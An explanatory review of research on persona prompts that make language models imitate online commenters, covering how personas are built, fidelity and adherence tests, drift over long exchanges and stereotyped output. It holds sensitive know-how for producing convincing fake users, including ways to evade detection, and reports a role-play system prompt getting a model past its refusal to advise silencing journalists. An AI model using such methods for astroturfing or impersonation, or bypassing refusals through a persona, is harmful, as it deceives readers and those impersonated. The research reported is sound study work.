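# Persona prompts that make language models imitate online users: methods, fidelity and risks

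## What a persona prompt is, and what it means to imitate a user

A persona prompt instructs a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write as a described person. The description may give an age, a job, an income, a home town and some opinions, and the prompt often includes rules about vocabulary, tone and length. Given this prompt and a post, the model writes a comment that the person might leave. The person being imitated, called the target user, may be real or invented. Researchers use persona prompts to test designs for online platforms, to simulate public debate and to produce data that exposes no real person. The same prompts can also be used to fill a comment section with comments from people who do not exist.

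### Why a description changes the text that follows

A language model is a program that continues text. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the common example "Mary had a little", which most people would complete with "lamb". A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over enormous amounts of writing, compare each prediction with the word that came next, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the right word becomes more probable.

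Some of that writing is forum discussion. A model can better predict the next comment in an argument about rents if it can infer from the thread whether the next speaker is a landlord or a tenant, whether they are furious or joking, and how carefully they punctuate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that predicting how a thread continues requires simulating the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and personality traits.

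Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, turn this into a formula. Let c be the text so far, u the next utterance and z the speaker behind it, with all that speaker's beliefs and moods. Written as a sum, the formula is:

P(u | c) = Σ P(u | c, z) × P(z | c), over all speakers z

A persona prompt changes P(z | c), the probability the model gives to each speaker z in context c. Suppose a thread about rents gives tenants a probability of 60% and landlords 10%. Adding "the next comment is by a landlord" at the top shifts nearly all of the probability to landlords, and with it to the vocabulary and grievances that landlords showed in the training text. The prompt does this without changing the model's parameters. The description is more text to continue, and the most likely continuation of text about a landlord is something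 a landlord would write.

The use of persona prompts to populate a forum goes back to *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022), which presents a tool that fills a mock-up of a Reddit community before any real person has joined it. The designer supplies the community's goal, its rules and about ten personas, each consisting of a name and a short phrase. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, then expands the ten personas to a thousand. For each post, the tool creates an unfinished document for GPT-3 to complete. One introduces Layla Li, a college student who wants to be a social worker, lists what her comments are not (anti-therapy, trolling and so on), states that she posted a headline to a psychotherapy forum, and ends just after an opening HTML tag. GPT-3 added a line recommending therapy to everyone, then the closing tag, which was the tool's signal to stop.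 For replies, the tool includes the thread so far and describes the next speaker, such as Tom Cheng, a recovering addict who likes to spot bad therapists.

Park and colleagues wrote half-finished documents because the original GPT-3 was a base model, which continued text but did not reliably follow instructions. According to CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, this model might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the line came from an exam paper. Developers address this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of instructions and responses that carry them out.

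Tuned models also take standing instructions in a system prompt, which an application's developer writes and the person chatting normally does not see. A persona prompt can go there. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter shows an example of the single sequence the model receives, which consists of a one-line system prompt telling the chatbot to talk like a pirate, then the user's question, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The description therefore still comes at the start of a text that the model continues, but a tuned model is much more likely to treat it as an instruction. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, even a one-sentence role changes a model's behaviour and tone.

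Tuning makes a model worse at imitating people, because it trains the model towards one consistent assistant's voice. Kang and colleagues compared seven open models before and after tuning, on Reddit threads and four other collections of dialogue. The tuned versions gave high probability to their own output and much lower probability to what people had written. The base versions gave the two about equal probability, as a model of human conversation should. The comparison is a little unfair to persona prompts, though, because Kang and colleagues told the tuned models only to continue the conversation as the user, with no description or style rules. They therefore measured how strongly the models favour their default voice. The largest model also had only 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Marks and colleagues think that tuning mostly refines a single character, the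 Assistant, from the range of characters that the model already had. If they are right, a prompt should still be able to bring out the others.

### Invented people, types of people and real accounts

Layla Li is an invented person who exists only as a written description, so that is the only basis for judging whether a comment is wrong for her.

A prompt that begins "You are a conservative voter" has the model imitate a type of person. A researcher can check the results against the group, by testing whether a thousand such comments show the same spread of opinion as a thousand conservative voters. A real account is the most demanding target, because a researcher can hide one of the owner's past comments, have the model write its own, and compare the two.

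*From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, divides the field differently, into demographic personas, well-known characters such as Socrates, and individualized personas built from a user's data. An invented, ordinary commenter does not clearly fit any of these categories.

A name, an age and a job seem to describe one person, but they fit a great many people. Kang and colleagues say that any short list of traits "massively underspecifies an individual", so a model given the same list twice may invent a nurse with two children the first time and none the second. This is not an error, since both nurses fit the list. Anyone who wants her to stay the same person has to add each new fact to the prompt as it appears, or start from a long life story. The same problem arises with real accounts, because a true description of one bus driver in Hull also fits his colleagues.

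### Descriptions, past posts and further training

Description-based prompting gives the model a written profile. To create profiles for real accounts, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, had a large model read up to 30 of a user's comments and write a sketch in the second person ("You are...", "You write...") covering who the user is, how they use language, what they believe and how they behave in arguments. The instructions told the model to say so if the user was unremarkable. Schwager and colleagues call description-based prompting explicit conditioning. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of design choices in simulated societies, this is the more common approach because it is simple and takes few resources. The study also cites evidence that demographic descriptions push models towards stereotypes.

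History-based prompting shows the model the user's own past posts instead of a profile. Schwager and colleagues, who call it implicit conditioning, supplied between 3 and 29 earlier exchanges, formatted as though the model had written the user's replies earlier in the same chat. The model then has to continue in the same style. This may work well, since Anthropic's guide ranks examples among the most reliable ways to steer tone and format.

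An active user may have far more history than is useful in one prompt. The usual solution is retrieval, in which software searches the old posts and inserts only those relevant to the current thread. In *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used roughly 950 recorded actions per user from Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. Their system ranks a user's past actions with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, and keeps the top five. Five worked best because fewer left out relevant history and more added repetition and noise.

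Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training, here on users' posts. These posts don't have to include the target user's. Schwager and colleagues trained on 3,800 users in each language and tested on 650 others, so the training could teach a model how people on that platform reply, but anything particular to the target had to come from the prompt. Developers can also fine-tune a model to imitate a type of user. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* describes a project called BluePrint that groups similar users into clusters so that developers can train a separate model for each cluster.

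In practice, people mix these methods. Zhang and colleagues' system combines a profile, retrieved history and fine-tuning. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) pairs a user's history with a persona that a small model summarised from that history. The prompt in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) combines a written persona with similar threads the user took part in earlier. It also includes the word count of the real message. This makes the generated and real messages easier to compare, but an impersonator would have no real message to take the count from.

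### Plausibility, adherence and individual fidelity

"Realistic" can mean several things when applied to a comment, and much of the confusion about persona prompts comes from running them together. Take an invented case. A persona prompt describes a 61-year-old retired bus driver from Hull who distrusts the city council. The style rules ask for lower case, no emoji and at most 30 words. Under an article about closing a shopping street to cars, the model writes:

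> drove a bus down there for 22 years. shut it to cars and half them shops will be gone by christmas, not that the council cares

Plausibility is whether a comment looks as if some human wrote it, and adherence is whether it fits the traits and rules in the prompt. This comment is plausible, and it adheres to the prompt, including the word limit.

Suppose the profile came from a real account whose owner spent 22 years stuck behind parked cars on that street and has been asking for years to have them banned. Every line of the profile is true, but the comment is the opposite of what he would write. It fails on individual fidelity, which is whether a comment matches what a particular person would write, in content and in style.

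The measures can give different results in other ways too. If the prompt also forbade mentioning the job, the same comment would fail on adherence but be just as plausible. A profile is someone's summary of a person, and people can depart from it. If the man's real reply was "About time!!" followed by a row of clapping hands, a model that produced exactly that would have imitated him perfectly but broken two of its style rules.

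*Social Simulacra* tested only whether generated conversations were plausible. Park and colleagues regenerated conversations for 50 Reddit communities created after GPT-3's release, then showed people one real and one generated conversation from each community and asked which was real. Each participant did this 100 times. They chose wrongly in 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Without personas, the error rate fell to about a third, so the personas helped. Removing the description of the community had a larger effect, lowering the error rate to 21%. Conversations written by paid human volunteers for the same forums fooled people only 32% of the time, which suggests that judges were looking for a fit with the forum rather than for signs of a machine. These results don't measure individual fidelity, because Layla Li and the other invented users have no real comments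 to match.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on social simulation with language models used believability as their main check. Schwager and colleagues object that a convincing-looking comment shows only "surface plausibility", and they ask whether a model can reproduce what the actual user did. In one of their examples, someone complains about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user answered "Story of my life", with a laughing emoji. A fine-tuned model, given that user's profile and history, told the complainer to be grateful for having a job. Plenty of people online would write the model's reply, but it is nearly the opposite of what this user wrote.

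Individual fidelity is hard to measure because a person could have written several things, and the record contains only one of them. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence, so researchers average over hundreds of users. Commenting is also only part of what a user does. Zhang and colleagues point out that a plausible comment is still wrong if the user would have replied to someone else in the thread or just pressed "like". Their own data cover only occasions when the user did something, so their system never has to predict when a user would do nothing.

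Matching a group's overall behavior also does not show that its individual members are imitated accurately. Very different sets of individual rules can produce the same overall pattern, a problem that *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) adopts from older work on simulation. For example, a thousand simulated voters can split 60 to 40, as the real voters did, even if most of them vote differently from the people they imitate.

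### What people use it for, and the worry

How closely a persona prompt must imitate real users depends on its purpose. The 16 designers who tried Park and colleagues' tool wanted to see what might go wrong in a community they were planning. Plausible trolls were enough for this, and the designers did not need accurate forecasts. After reading the generated posts, 15 of them revised their plans.

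Some researchers use personas in large social simulations. *SocioVerse2* (2026) runs 19,235 simulated people through 15 time steps, using about 275,000 calls to a language model. The paper cautions that such models may over-represent English-language and Western perspectives, and that claims about real causes and effects need checking outside the simulation. Other researchers use personas as stand-ins for survey respondents. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) mentions model-written advertisements for particular audiences, which matched or beat human-written ones at influencing engagement.

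Privacy is another motive, because real posts can reveal who wrote them. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. *RedditPersona* (2026) lists datasets of social media users built to preserve privacy. Other datasets, such as SynthPAI, consist of comments by fictional users.

The worry is that all of this works equally well for someone who posts the results and hides where they came from, as covert campaigns have already done. Park and colleagues warned in 2022 of astroturfing (fake grassroots support), mass harassment and propaganda. They proposed that only vetted designers should get access, and that whoever hosts such a tool should log its output and search the web for copies. These measures protect a single tool but do little about a method that anyone with a language model can repeat.

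Schwager and colleagues warn that an impersonator can scrape a real account's public posting history instead of breaking into the account. Their fine-tuned models performed well with five to ten examples, though part of that performance was general skill at writing replies, which the models also showed with no history. Schwager and colleagues used posts from people who had not agreed to have a model copy how they write, and they share the trained models only on request, for scientific use.

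## How an invented user is built from a profile and style rules

An invented user has no posting history to copy, so whoever builds one has to supply a biography, opinions, a way of typing and a rule for which comments the user will answer. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) did this for SynthPAI, a dataset of simulated Reddit discussions for research on how much a stranger can infer from someone's posts. Their paper, *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, includes the prompts they used.

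A preview version of GPT-4 wrote all the text in SynthPAI. It was a leading model when the paper came out in 2024 but is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so SynthPAI is better evidence of how people build invented users than of how convincing those users can now be.

### From eight attributes to a writing style

Each SynthPAI user starts as eight attributes: age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. Yukhymenko and colleagues showed GPT-4 a few hand-written profiles and asked it for 50 more at a time. They asked for a realistic spread of people, each with a job, education, home and income that fit together. After checking the results by hand, they had 300 profiles, with ages from 19 to 75 and about 220 different occupations.

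The eight attributes don't cover how a person types, so GPT-4 had to guess. In a second prompt, it received one profile, phrased as "You are...", and was asked to describe its own writing style on Reddit. The prompt included five worked examples and notes that age and education are big influences on style and that people online often neglect capitals and punctuation. For a 35-year-old software engineer in Zurich, GPT-4 described a "casual yet articulate" style with mostly correct grammar, some programming jargon and, because he was born in Cleveland, occasional American phrases.

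GPT-4 generated the description of how the Zurich engineer writes, and nobody compared it with posts by real engineers in Zurich. Much of the description is also too vague to act as a rule. For example, aiming for a balance between clarity and approachability could describe almost anyone, whereas a rule such as "no capital letters" is easy to follow and check.

### Choosing a thread and a comment to answer

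In the simulation, each profile drives an agent, a language model that the software calls repeatedly to act as that user. One agent opens a thread with a question and a short personal story, modelled on real Reddit posts. The question is chosen to draw out one of the attributes, such as income. Each of the other agents then sees the opening post and its own profile, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would find the post interesting to reply to. The average thread had 34 participants.

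The agents take turns over two rounds. At each turn an agent may reply or stay silent, with a 70% chance of replying at first and a lower chance later. If it replies, the software has to pick a comment for it to answer, so it scores every comment in the thread. With the notation slightly simplified, the formula is:

score = (5m + 2r + k) / n

Here m is the number of comments the agent has already written in that branch of the thread, k is the number other users have written there, r is 1 for the opening post and 0 for anything else, and n is the length of the chain leading to the comment. Suppose a comment is at the end of a chain of four, not counting the opening post. If other users wrote all four, the score is 4/4 = 1. If the agent wrote one of them, the score is (5 + 3)/4 = 2. The software then draws at random from the ten top-scoring comments, favouring higher scores.

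The weights reflect assumptions that newcomers usually answer the opening post because it is the most visible, that people return to threads where someone may have replied to them, and that interest fades as an exchange gets longer. Yukhymenko and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not estimate them from Reddit data. The simulation also has no upvotes, which strongly affect what people see on Reddit.

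### What each line of the prompt is for

To write a comment, the model receives a system prompt with the persona and a second message with the thread. The table lists the parts of the system prompt for the Zurich engineer. The two lines about hiding and reflecting the profile come from the general template, because the filled-in example in the paper omits them.

| Line in the prompt | What it is for |
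|---|---|
| "You are a 35 year old male, working as a software engineer" | Sets who is speaking. His home, birthplace, degree and relationship status follow in the same form. |
| 250,000 Swiss francs a year, "which puts you at very high income level in Zurich" | Tells the model what the salary means locally. |
| "You are always very critical and disagreeing with others there" | Counteracts the model's tendency to agree. |
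| "DO NOT reveal where you live in an obvious manner" | Stops the model from reciting the profile. |
| "your response should strongly reflect your profile" | Makes the user's background show in the anecdotes and attitudes. |
| "Your comment should contain between 5 and 10 words" | Keeps the comment as short as a quick reply. |
| "use simple english with standard internet vocabulary, like a teenager even" | Suppresses the polished vocabulary of a chatbot. |
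| The style description ("casual yet articulate" and so on) | Gives this user the same voice in every thread. |

Together, the two lines about the profile call for comments that hint at the author's details without stating them. A comment that names its author's home town is useless for studying inference, while anyone could have written a comment with no trace of its author. One SynthPAI user, a 25-year-old gym trainer in Rio de Janeiro, never names the city but mentions street workouts and "block parties with samba beats".

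The prompt includes the line about disagreeing because chat models, which developers train to be helpful and pleasant, agree too readily. A forum full of such users would have no arguments. Yukhymenko and colleagues therefore made agents critical with a probability of 0.7. The line seems to have worked better in one of their two sample threads than in the other. In a discussion about staying single, several agents answer praise of the single life with remarks about loneliness. In a discussion about gender roles at work, dozens of agents name their own field and report that it is biased too, with comments such as "even law isn't immune", "even pr ain't safe" and "academia's got hidden bias traps all over". The opening post did ask for such stories, but hardly anyone disputes its premise, which would be unusual on Reddit.

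Some of the engineer's instructions also contradict each other. His style description requires correct grammar and well-structured comments, but a line in every user's prompt requires a teenager's vocabulary, and the word limit leaves no room for structure. The description comes with a sample comment of about a hundred words, ten times the limit. The sample includes the phrase "here in Zurich", although the template gives "here in Dublin" as an example of what not to write. The shared line about teenage vocabulary also pulls a retired professor and a part-time barista towards the same voice.

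The second message contains the branch of the thread that the agent is answering, bans emojis and hashtags, and sets out a fixed order for the output. The model first summarises the discussion, then what it knows about itself, including anything it has already said in the thread. It then reasons about whether it has grounds to disagree and whether it has anything new to add. Finally, it does a "style check", which covers the writing style, the word limit and repeated phrases, and writes the comment.

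The style check comes before the comment, so it works as a plan. In one printed example, an agent who works in finance writes that its "upcoming comment" will be conversational and short, and then writes "finance? mostly guys still but definitely changing slowly". This comment follows the plan, but the format has no step for checking the finished comment. A second call to the model could check it, but that would roughly double the number of calls.

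### What the human study tested

The finished dataset has 300 profiles, 103 threads and 7,823 comments, or about 26 comments per user. Half of the comments are at most 69 characters long. Yukhymenko and colleagues read all of them and fixed 23 that contained errors such as gibberish or stray code.

The researchers then tested whether people could tell the comments from real ones. They drew 500 comments from SynthPAI and 500 from AskReddit, a large question-and-answer forum on Reddit, all at least five words long. Forty native English speakers each judged 50 comments, with two people judging each comment. Of the 2,000 judgements, 51.9% were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants answered "human" 792 times out of 1,000 for synthetic comments and 830 times out of 1,000 for real ones.

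The participants knew that some of the comments came from a language model, but they answered "human" 81% of the time. They had been told to answer "no" if something looked odd, such as strange wording. A casual remark of ten words seldom contains anything odd, while longer comments gave them more to notice. One synthetic comment in the study claims that studying "opened doors those local winds couldn't ruffle", which few people would write. The generation settings may partly explain such phrases, because they heavily penalised repeated words. Language models did little better than people when Yukhymenko and colleagues gave them the same task. GPT-4 was right 53.3% of the time and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, 53.4%.

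The test measured only whether single comments seemed plausible. Participants never saw a thread, so they could not notice if many users made the same point. They never saw a profile either, so the result can't show whether a comment fit its own profile better than a different one. The profiles did influence the text, because language models could often infer a user's attributes from all of that user's comments together. The study had no comparison group of comments written without the style descriptions, so it is unknown whether those descriptions made any difference.

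### Adding traits, and then borrowing real styles

Describing invented users in more detail is an obvious way to make them more distinct. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) tried this in *AI-human hybrid conversations* before settling on another design. They were studying whether AI participants can improve online discussions, so they needed agents that do not all sound alike.

Their example uses a Reddit post reporting that Childish Gambino's song "This Is America" would enter the US chart at number one. They had a model write five comments on the post for each of four user descriptions. The first description gave only age and gender. The second added a Myers-Briggs personality type, which sorts people into categories such as introvert and extravert. The third added ten measures from LIWC, software that scores a text on things like sentence length, swearing and the use of "I". The fourth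 used all 26 available LIWC measures.

The comments became somewhat richer but stayed much alike. The first comment begins "Not surprised at all" with age and gender alone, "Not surprised honestly" with personality added, and "Honestly not surprised" with all 26 measures. All four sets contain the phrase "one of those moments" and a commenter who says they are not really a fan, or don't follow the charts, but can see why the song is number one.

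This is weak evidence about detailed descriptions in general, because it covers a single post and the prompt described the average of a group (8% over 35, 40% female) rather than one person. A model asked to speak for an average is unlikely to say anything unusual. But Chakraborty and colleagues also found that long lists of attributes gave the model too many cues to reconcile, and the Zurich prompt has the same problem. A number such as a LIWC score for "analytic" language is also hard for a person or a model to turn into a sentence.

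They therefore took their styles from real behaviour, starting with about five million Reddit comments by some 10,000 users. The comments were written before ChatGPT existed, so they are unlikely to include machine-written text. Within each of four subject areas, software grouped users by their LIWC scores and by how much they posted. The grouping left out age, gender and personality because in earlier attempts the demographic traits had dominated, producing groups that differed more in who the members were than in how they wrote. This gave 17 writing styles. The five in technology, for example, include long technical explanations, first-person stories about fixing a problem, and very short replies full of internet slang. Combining each style with two age groups and two genders produced 68 personas.

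Unlike SynthPAI's personas, these are defined mostly by style. The prompt gives no job, income or home town, only a gender and whether the user is over 35. For style, it includes a description generated from the group's scores by fixed rules, the scores themselves, and up to five comments by real members of the group. Those comments make this partly history-based prompting, although the history belongs to a type of user rather than one target user. The prompt also forbids openings like "As a woman...". The model chooses which comment to answer, so the design needs no scoring formula.

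Chakraborty and colleagues tested the personas on 120 Reddit threads with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Without a persona, its comments averaged 79 words, against 34 for the human comments. With personas, the average fell to 36, and the use of "I" and "my" also came close to the human level. The range of ideas improved less. The researchers used software to represent each comment's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the comments within a thread were, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.541 without personas, 0.458 with them and 0.225 for people, so the personas closed about a quarter of the gap. The comments also remained much more polite than real ones, with about a third of the toxicity.

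Some of the remaining sameness probably comes from using one model for all 68 personas. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured Moltbook, a social network where AI agents built on various models write everything, and found a similarity of 0.321. The comparison is loose because Moltbook discussions differ in subject from Reddit's and are often about AI itself. If it holds, someone filling a forum with invented users might get more variety by using several models than by writing longer profiles.

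The researchers also tested versions of the personas that had only the demographics or only the style material. For each version, they measured how much the mix of topics in the generated comments differed from the mix in comments by real users of the same kind, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). The full personas scored 0.156, the demographics-only ones 0.163 and the style-only ones 0.162. These differences are tiny and, by the usual standard, not statistically significant. But the test covers only what the comments are about, and the style material should matter more for how they sound.

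### Style rules as separate settings

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) keeps invented styles but makes the rules much more specific. Unlike SynthPAI, which Yukhymenko also led, it rewrites messages that people send to chatbots, so that AI training data sounds less uniform. Its results may not carry over to social-media comments, where the model has to decide what to say as well as how to say it. The team released 743,010 profiles on terms that forbid presenting the output as a real person's words.

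Each profile has a background layer, with facts such as age, job, education and native language, and a style layer. The style layer consists mainly of seven settings: capitalisation, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typos, message structure, and greetings or sign-offs. Most settings have a menu of options. Punctuation, for example, can be standard, omit full stops at the end, or use "..." heavily. The profile also includes two to four personal quirks and an example message. To limit stereotypes, the instructions rule out any quirk that would suit most people of the same region, gender or education.

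Stereotypes also affected the choice of jobs. In early versions, invented people in Switzerland tended to be watchmakers or software engineers, like SynthPAI's man in Zurich. Doan and colleagues now draw the occupation at random, regardless of country, before a language model fills in the rest of the profile.

A comparison of the new profile format with older ones used 800 messages. Only the format changed, while the people described and the model doing the rewriting stayed the same. Another language model judged whether each rewrite had taken on the persona's style and still made the same request.

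| Profile format | Length in words | Style adopted | Request kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| One-line description with no style information | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| SynthPAI format | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| PersonaFactory format | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

Many persona prompts consist of a short description of who someone is, but the second row shows that such a description hardly changed how the text was written. The gap between the last two rows is harder to interpret, because the longer format also contains more information about style. When Doan and colleagues gave both formats the same content and length, the formats did equally well on style, and the separate settings were better only at preserving the request and sounding natural. Original SynthPAI profiles, with the style descriptions GPT-4 had written for them, also did as well as the new ones. The amount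 of style information in a prompt seems to matter more than its layout.

More style information led to exaggeration, with greetings, slang and emoji appearing several times as often in the rewritten messages as in real users' messages. An explicit limit of two such markers per message reduced this and kept most of the gain in style. Applying the quirks only a quarter of the time did not reliably help. The rewriting prompt also bans habits typical of chatbots, such as long dashes and the opening "Certainly!". In a small test, 11 AI experts judged 59% of the rewrites to be human writing and were right 55% of the time overall, though a trained classifier could still tell the rewrites from the originals.

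The persona's background sometimes affected the content as well. The prompt includes an instruction not to add material from the persona's life, but when the system rewrote a request for a poem about the cosmos in the voice of a young Vietnamese factory worker, it compared the beauty of the universe to watching a phone-repair video and dropped the request to explore humanity's place in the universe. This is an error in a chatbot request, but the phone-repair video would suit an invented Reddit comment, since SynthPAI's prompt includes instructions to add this kind of personal detail.

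The model almost always followed the style setting for emoji, but followed those for punctuation and capitalisation only moderately well. Messages grew longer for personas who write at length but barely shrank for terse ones, partly because a rewrite has to keep every detail of the original request. SynthPAI's comments don't have that constraint, and its prompts set a word limit, whereas Doan and colleagues' profiles describe a habit such as "terse one-liners".

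## Whether models follow the description they are given

Models follow other parts of a persona, from diet to political values, as unevenly as they follow style settings. The results also depend on how researchers test this, because a model can describe its persona correctly and then act out of character.

### Testing by interview and by action

In *PersonaGym*, Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested adherence by interviewing the persona. They gave ten models the same 200 short personas. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each persona, ten for each of five tasks: choosing an action, justifying an action, answering questions about oneself, speaking in the right style, and responding to provocation without becoming toxic. Two language models then graded every answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric with a sample answer for each grade.

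Style was the hardest task for most of the models, and seven of the ten averaged below 4 on it. Overall scores were close, and GPT-4.1 tied at 4.49 with Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model. Samuel and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable models are not necessarily better at playing personas, but the questions may also have been too easy to reveal differences between models. The provocation task is a poor measure of how well models imitate social media users because it gives top marks for staying polite. A model that faithfully imitated an abusive commenter would lose marks.

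*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks what the model does. The prompt contains a complete profile with hundreds of attributes, and the task never mentions the one being tested. For example, a persona whose profile includes a vegan diet has to order dinner, and software checks the order for meat. A task can take up to four forms: a questionnaire, a conversation, a website and a desktop program. In the conversation, the other speaker tries to talk the persona out of its preference ("just one salmon night?"). About four-fifths of the checks use fixed rules, and a language model judges the rest.

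Across this test's 2,460 tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash passed only 50.5%. The best current models therefore follow an unmentioned trait most of the time.

Passing in one form did not guarantee passing in another. Huang and colleagues ran 140 scenarios in all four forms on six OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80% and 89% of scenarios in each form but only 64% in all four, and the weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 38% in all four. Some of this drop comes from requiring four passes instead of one, since four unrelated tests with Astra's pass rates would give about 52%. Still, a questionnaire can overstate how well a model will keep to a persona in other forms. Luna did 16 percentage points worse in conversation than on the questionnaire, although Astra did equally well in both.

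A model can also identify itself as a persona without behaving like it. In *Personascope*, a test released in June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used several methods to have GPT-4.1 play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The model introduced itself as Voldemort with every method. But when they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from example answers refused, as an ordinary assistant would, while the version with a two-sentence system prompt answered in character. Asking a model who it is therefore proves little about how it will behave. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept its assistant identity even with the system prompt. The test's behaviour score mainly measures harmful answers from famous characters, so it can't show how well a model plays an ordinary commenter.

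### Which traits come through

Huang and colleagues also broke their results down by type of trait. The table gives the median model's pass rate for the two forms closest to writing comments.

| Type of trait | Questionnaire | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Health habits | 100% | 71% |
| Values | 86% | 88% |
| Attitude to risk | 75% | 90% |
| Communication habits | 60% | 69% |
| Food | 81% | 49% |
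| Media | 85% | 49% |
| Sports | 67% | 34% |

Under pressure from the other speaker, models kept to their assigned values and attitudes to risk but often abandoned everyday tastes. This may be partly because the benchmark counts reasonable exceptions as failures. A tennis fan might agree to watch football for once, whereas a vegan diet rules out salmon. Tasks about tastes also tend to test several traits at once, and the model fails unless it gets all of them right. On sports, the median model passed 73% of single-trait tasks and 44% of multi-trait tasks.

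Communication habits are the part of the benchmark most like style rules. The three leading models passed 68% to 79% of the tasks testing these habits, below their overall scores, but there were only 50 such tasks.

Only 22 of the 2,460 tasks test demographic traits. Such traits are hard to test this way because being 61, for example, doesn't imply any particular way of ordering dinner. As a result, age, sex and home town, which come first in many persona prompts, are among the traits for which it is least clear whether models follow the description.

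Models often leave out traits from the description they are given. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users asked an AI agent for help on the web, and a language model rated how well their messages expressed each of 11 parts of their profiles. On average, the messages clearly expressed 15% of the profile. Contradictions were less common than omissions. They occurred in 11% of runs, and about half came from expert users who were supposed to want every detail but asked for a brief answer. Omitting a trait is not necessarily a mistake, since real people don't list their attributes when they ask for help.

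### Holding a persona over a long exchange

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found models departing from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that the persona description has less influence on the next word as the conversation grows.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds, and the models answered the same test questions at different points. As the conversations grew longer, the models became less consistent and worse at reproducing the characters' knowledge and style. Their answers to a personality test also moved towards those they gave with no persona, which suggests that they were returning to their default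 voice. The decline was larger when the user wanted help with tasks such as recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character. All the conversations fitted within the length that the models can process, so the models still had the full description.

Leins and colleagues tested ways to reduce drift from a persona. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations lasted 28 turns, and language models that had not seen the persona rated the student's symptoms every four turns. Occasional two-sentence reminders of the persona reduced drift by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole prompt reduced it by 35% to 38%. The most effective method reduced drift by 87%. It used another model to compare the latest ratings with the first ones and write a specific correction, for example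 when the student had become too attentive. However, the corrections targeted the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to score the result, so the method may work less well for unmeasured behaviour.

Fine-tuning may also help. *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, measured how accurately software could identify the simulated speaker early and late in a meeting. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for models that were only prompted and 0.080 for fine-tuned models, but fine-tuning helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

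Drift should matter less when generating comments than in a long chat, because software like SynthPAI's starts fresh with the full description for every comment. Results seem to be fairly consistent across fresh starts. *Stable Personas* (2026) repeated the same personas in separate conversations and found that the choice of persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores. But those personas ranged from low to high intensity, which made them easy to tell apart, and the moderate ones varied most from one conversation to the next.

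### How a label becomes a caricature

When a prompt includes a label such as "working class", the model writes what it associates with the label. People rarely state their class when they comment, so much of the training text that contains the label is probably about the group rather than by its members. A model can therefore follow the label closely and still write comments that reflect how outsiders see the group.

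*Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for social class. The researchers collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities about poverty and frugality, and about expensive hobbies such as golf and sailing. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text to complete. One version of the prompt asked for the same style, tone and diction as the opening. Another added only that the writer had a lower or upper socioeconomic status. The researchers then compared the completions with the real endings on 94 features of style.

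The models used words of similar length for both groups until the class label was added, when all four exaggerated the real difference, giving the poorer posters shorter words than they really used and the richer posters longer ones. Mistral and Qwen, two of the open models, got other differences backwards. The richer posters wrote less than the poorer ones, but these two models wrote more when imitating them. The poorer posters used more words that appear only once in a text, perhaps because of slang, but the two models used fewer such words when imitating them.

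The real differences were small. One standard readability formula put the poorer group's Reddit posts at US school grade 7.0 and the richer group's at 7.2, so even a modest adjustment could overshoot. Bassignana and colleagues also inferred class from the communities people posted in, and people may write differently about debt than about sailing, whatever their income. Still, naming the class made the models' writing more distinct without making it more accurate, which is a problem for persona prompts that rely on an income to set the style.

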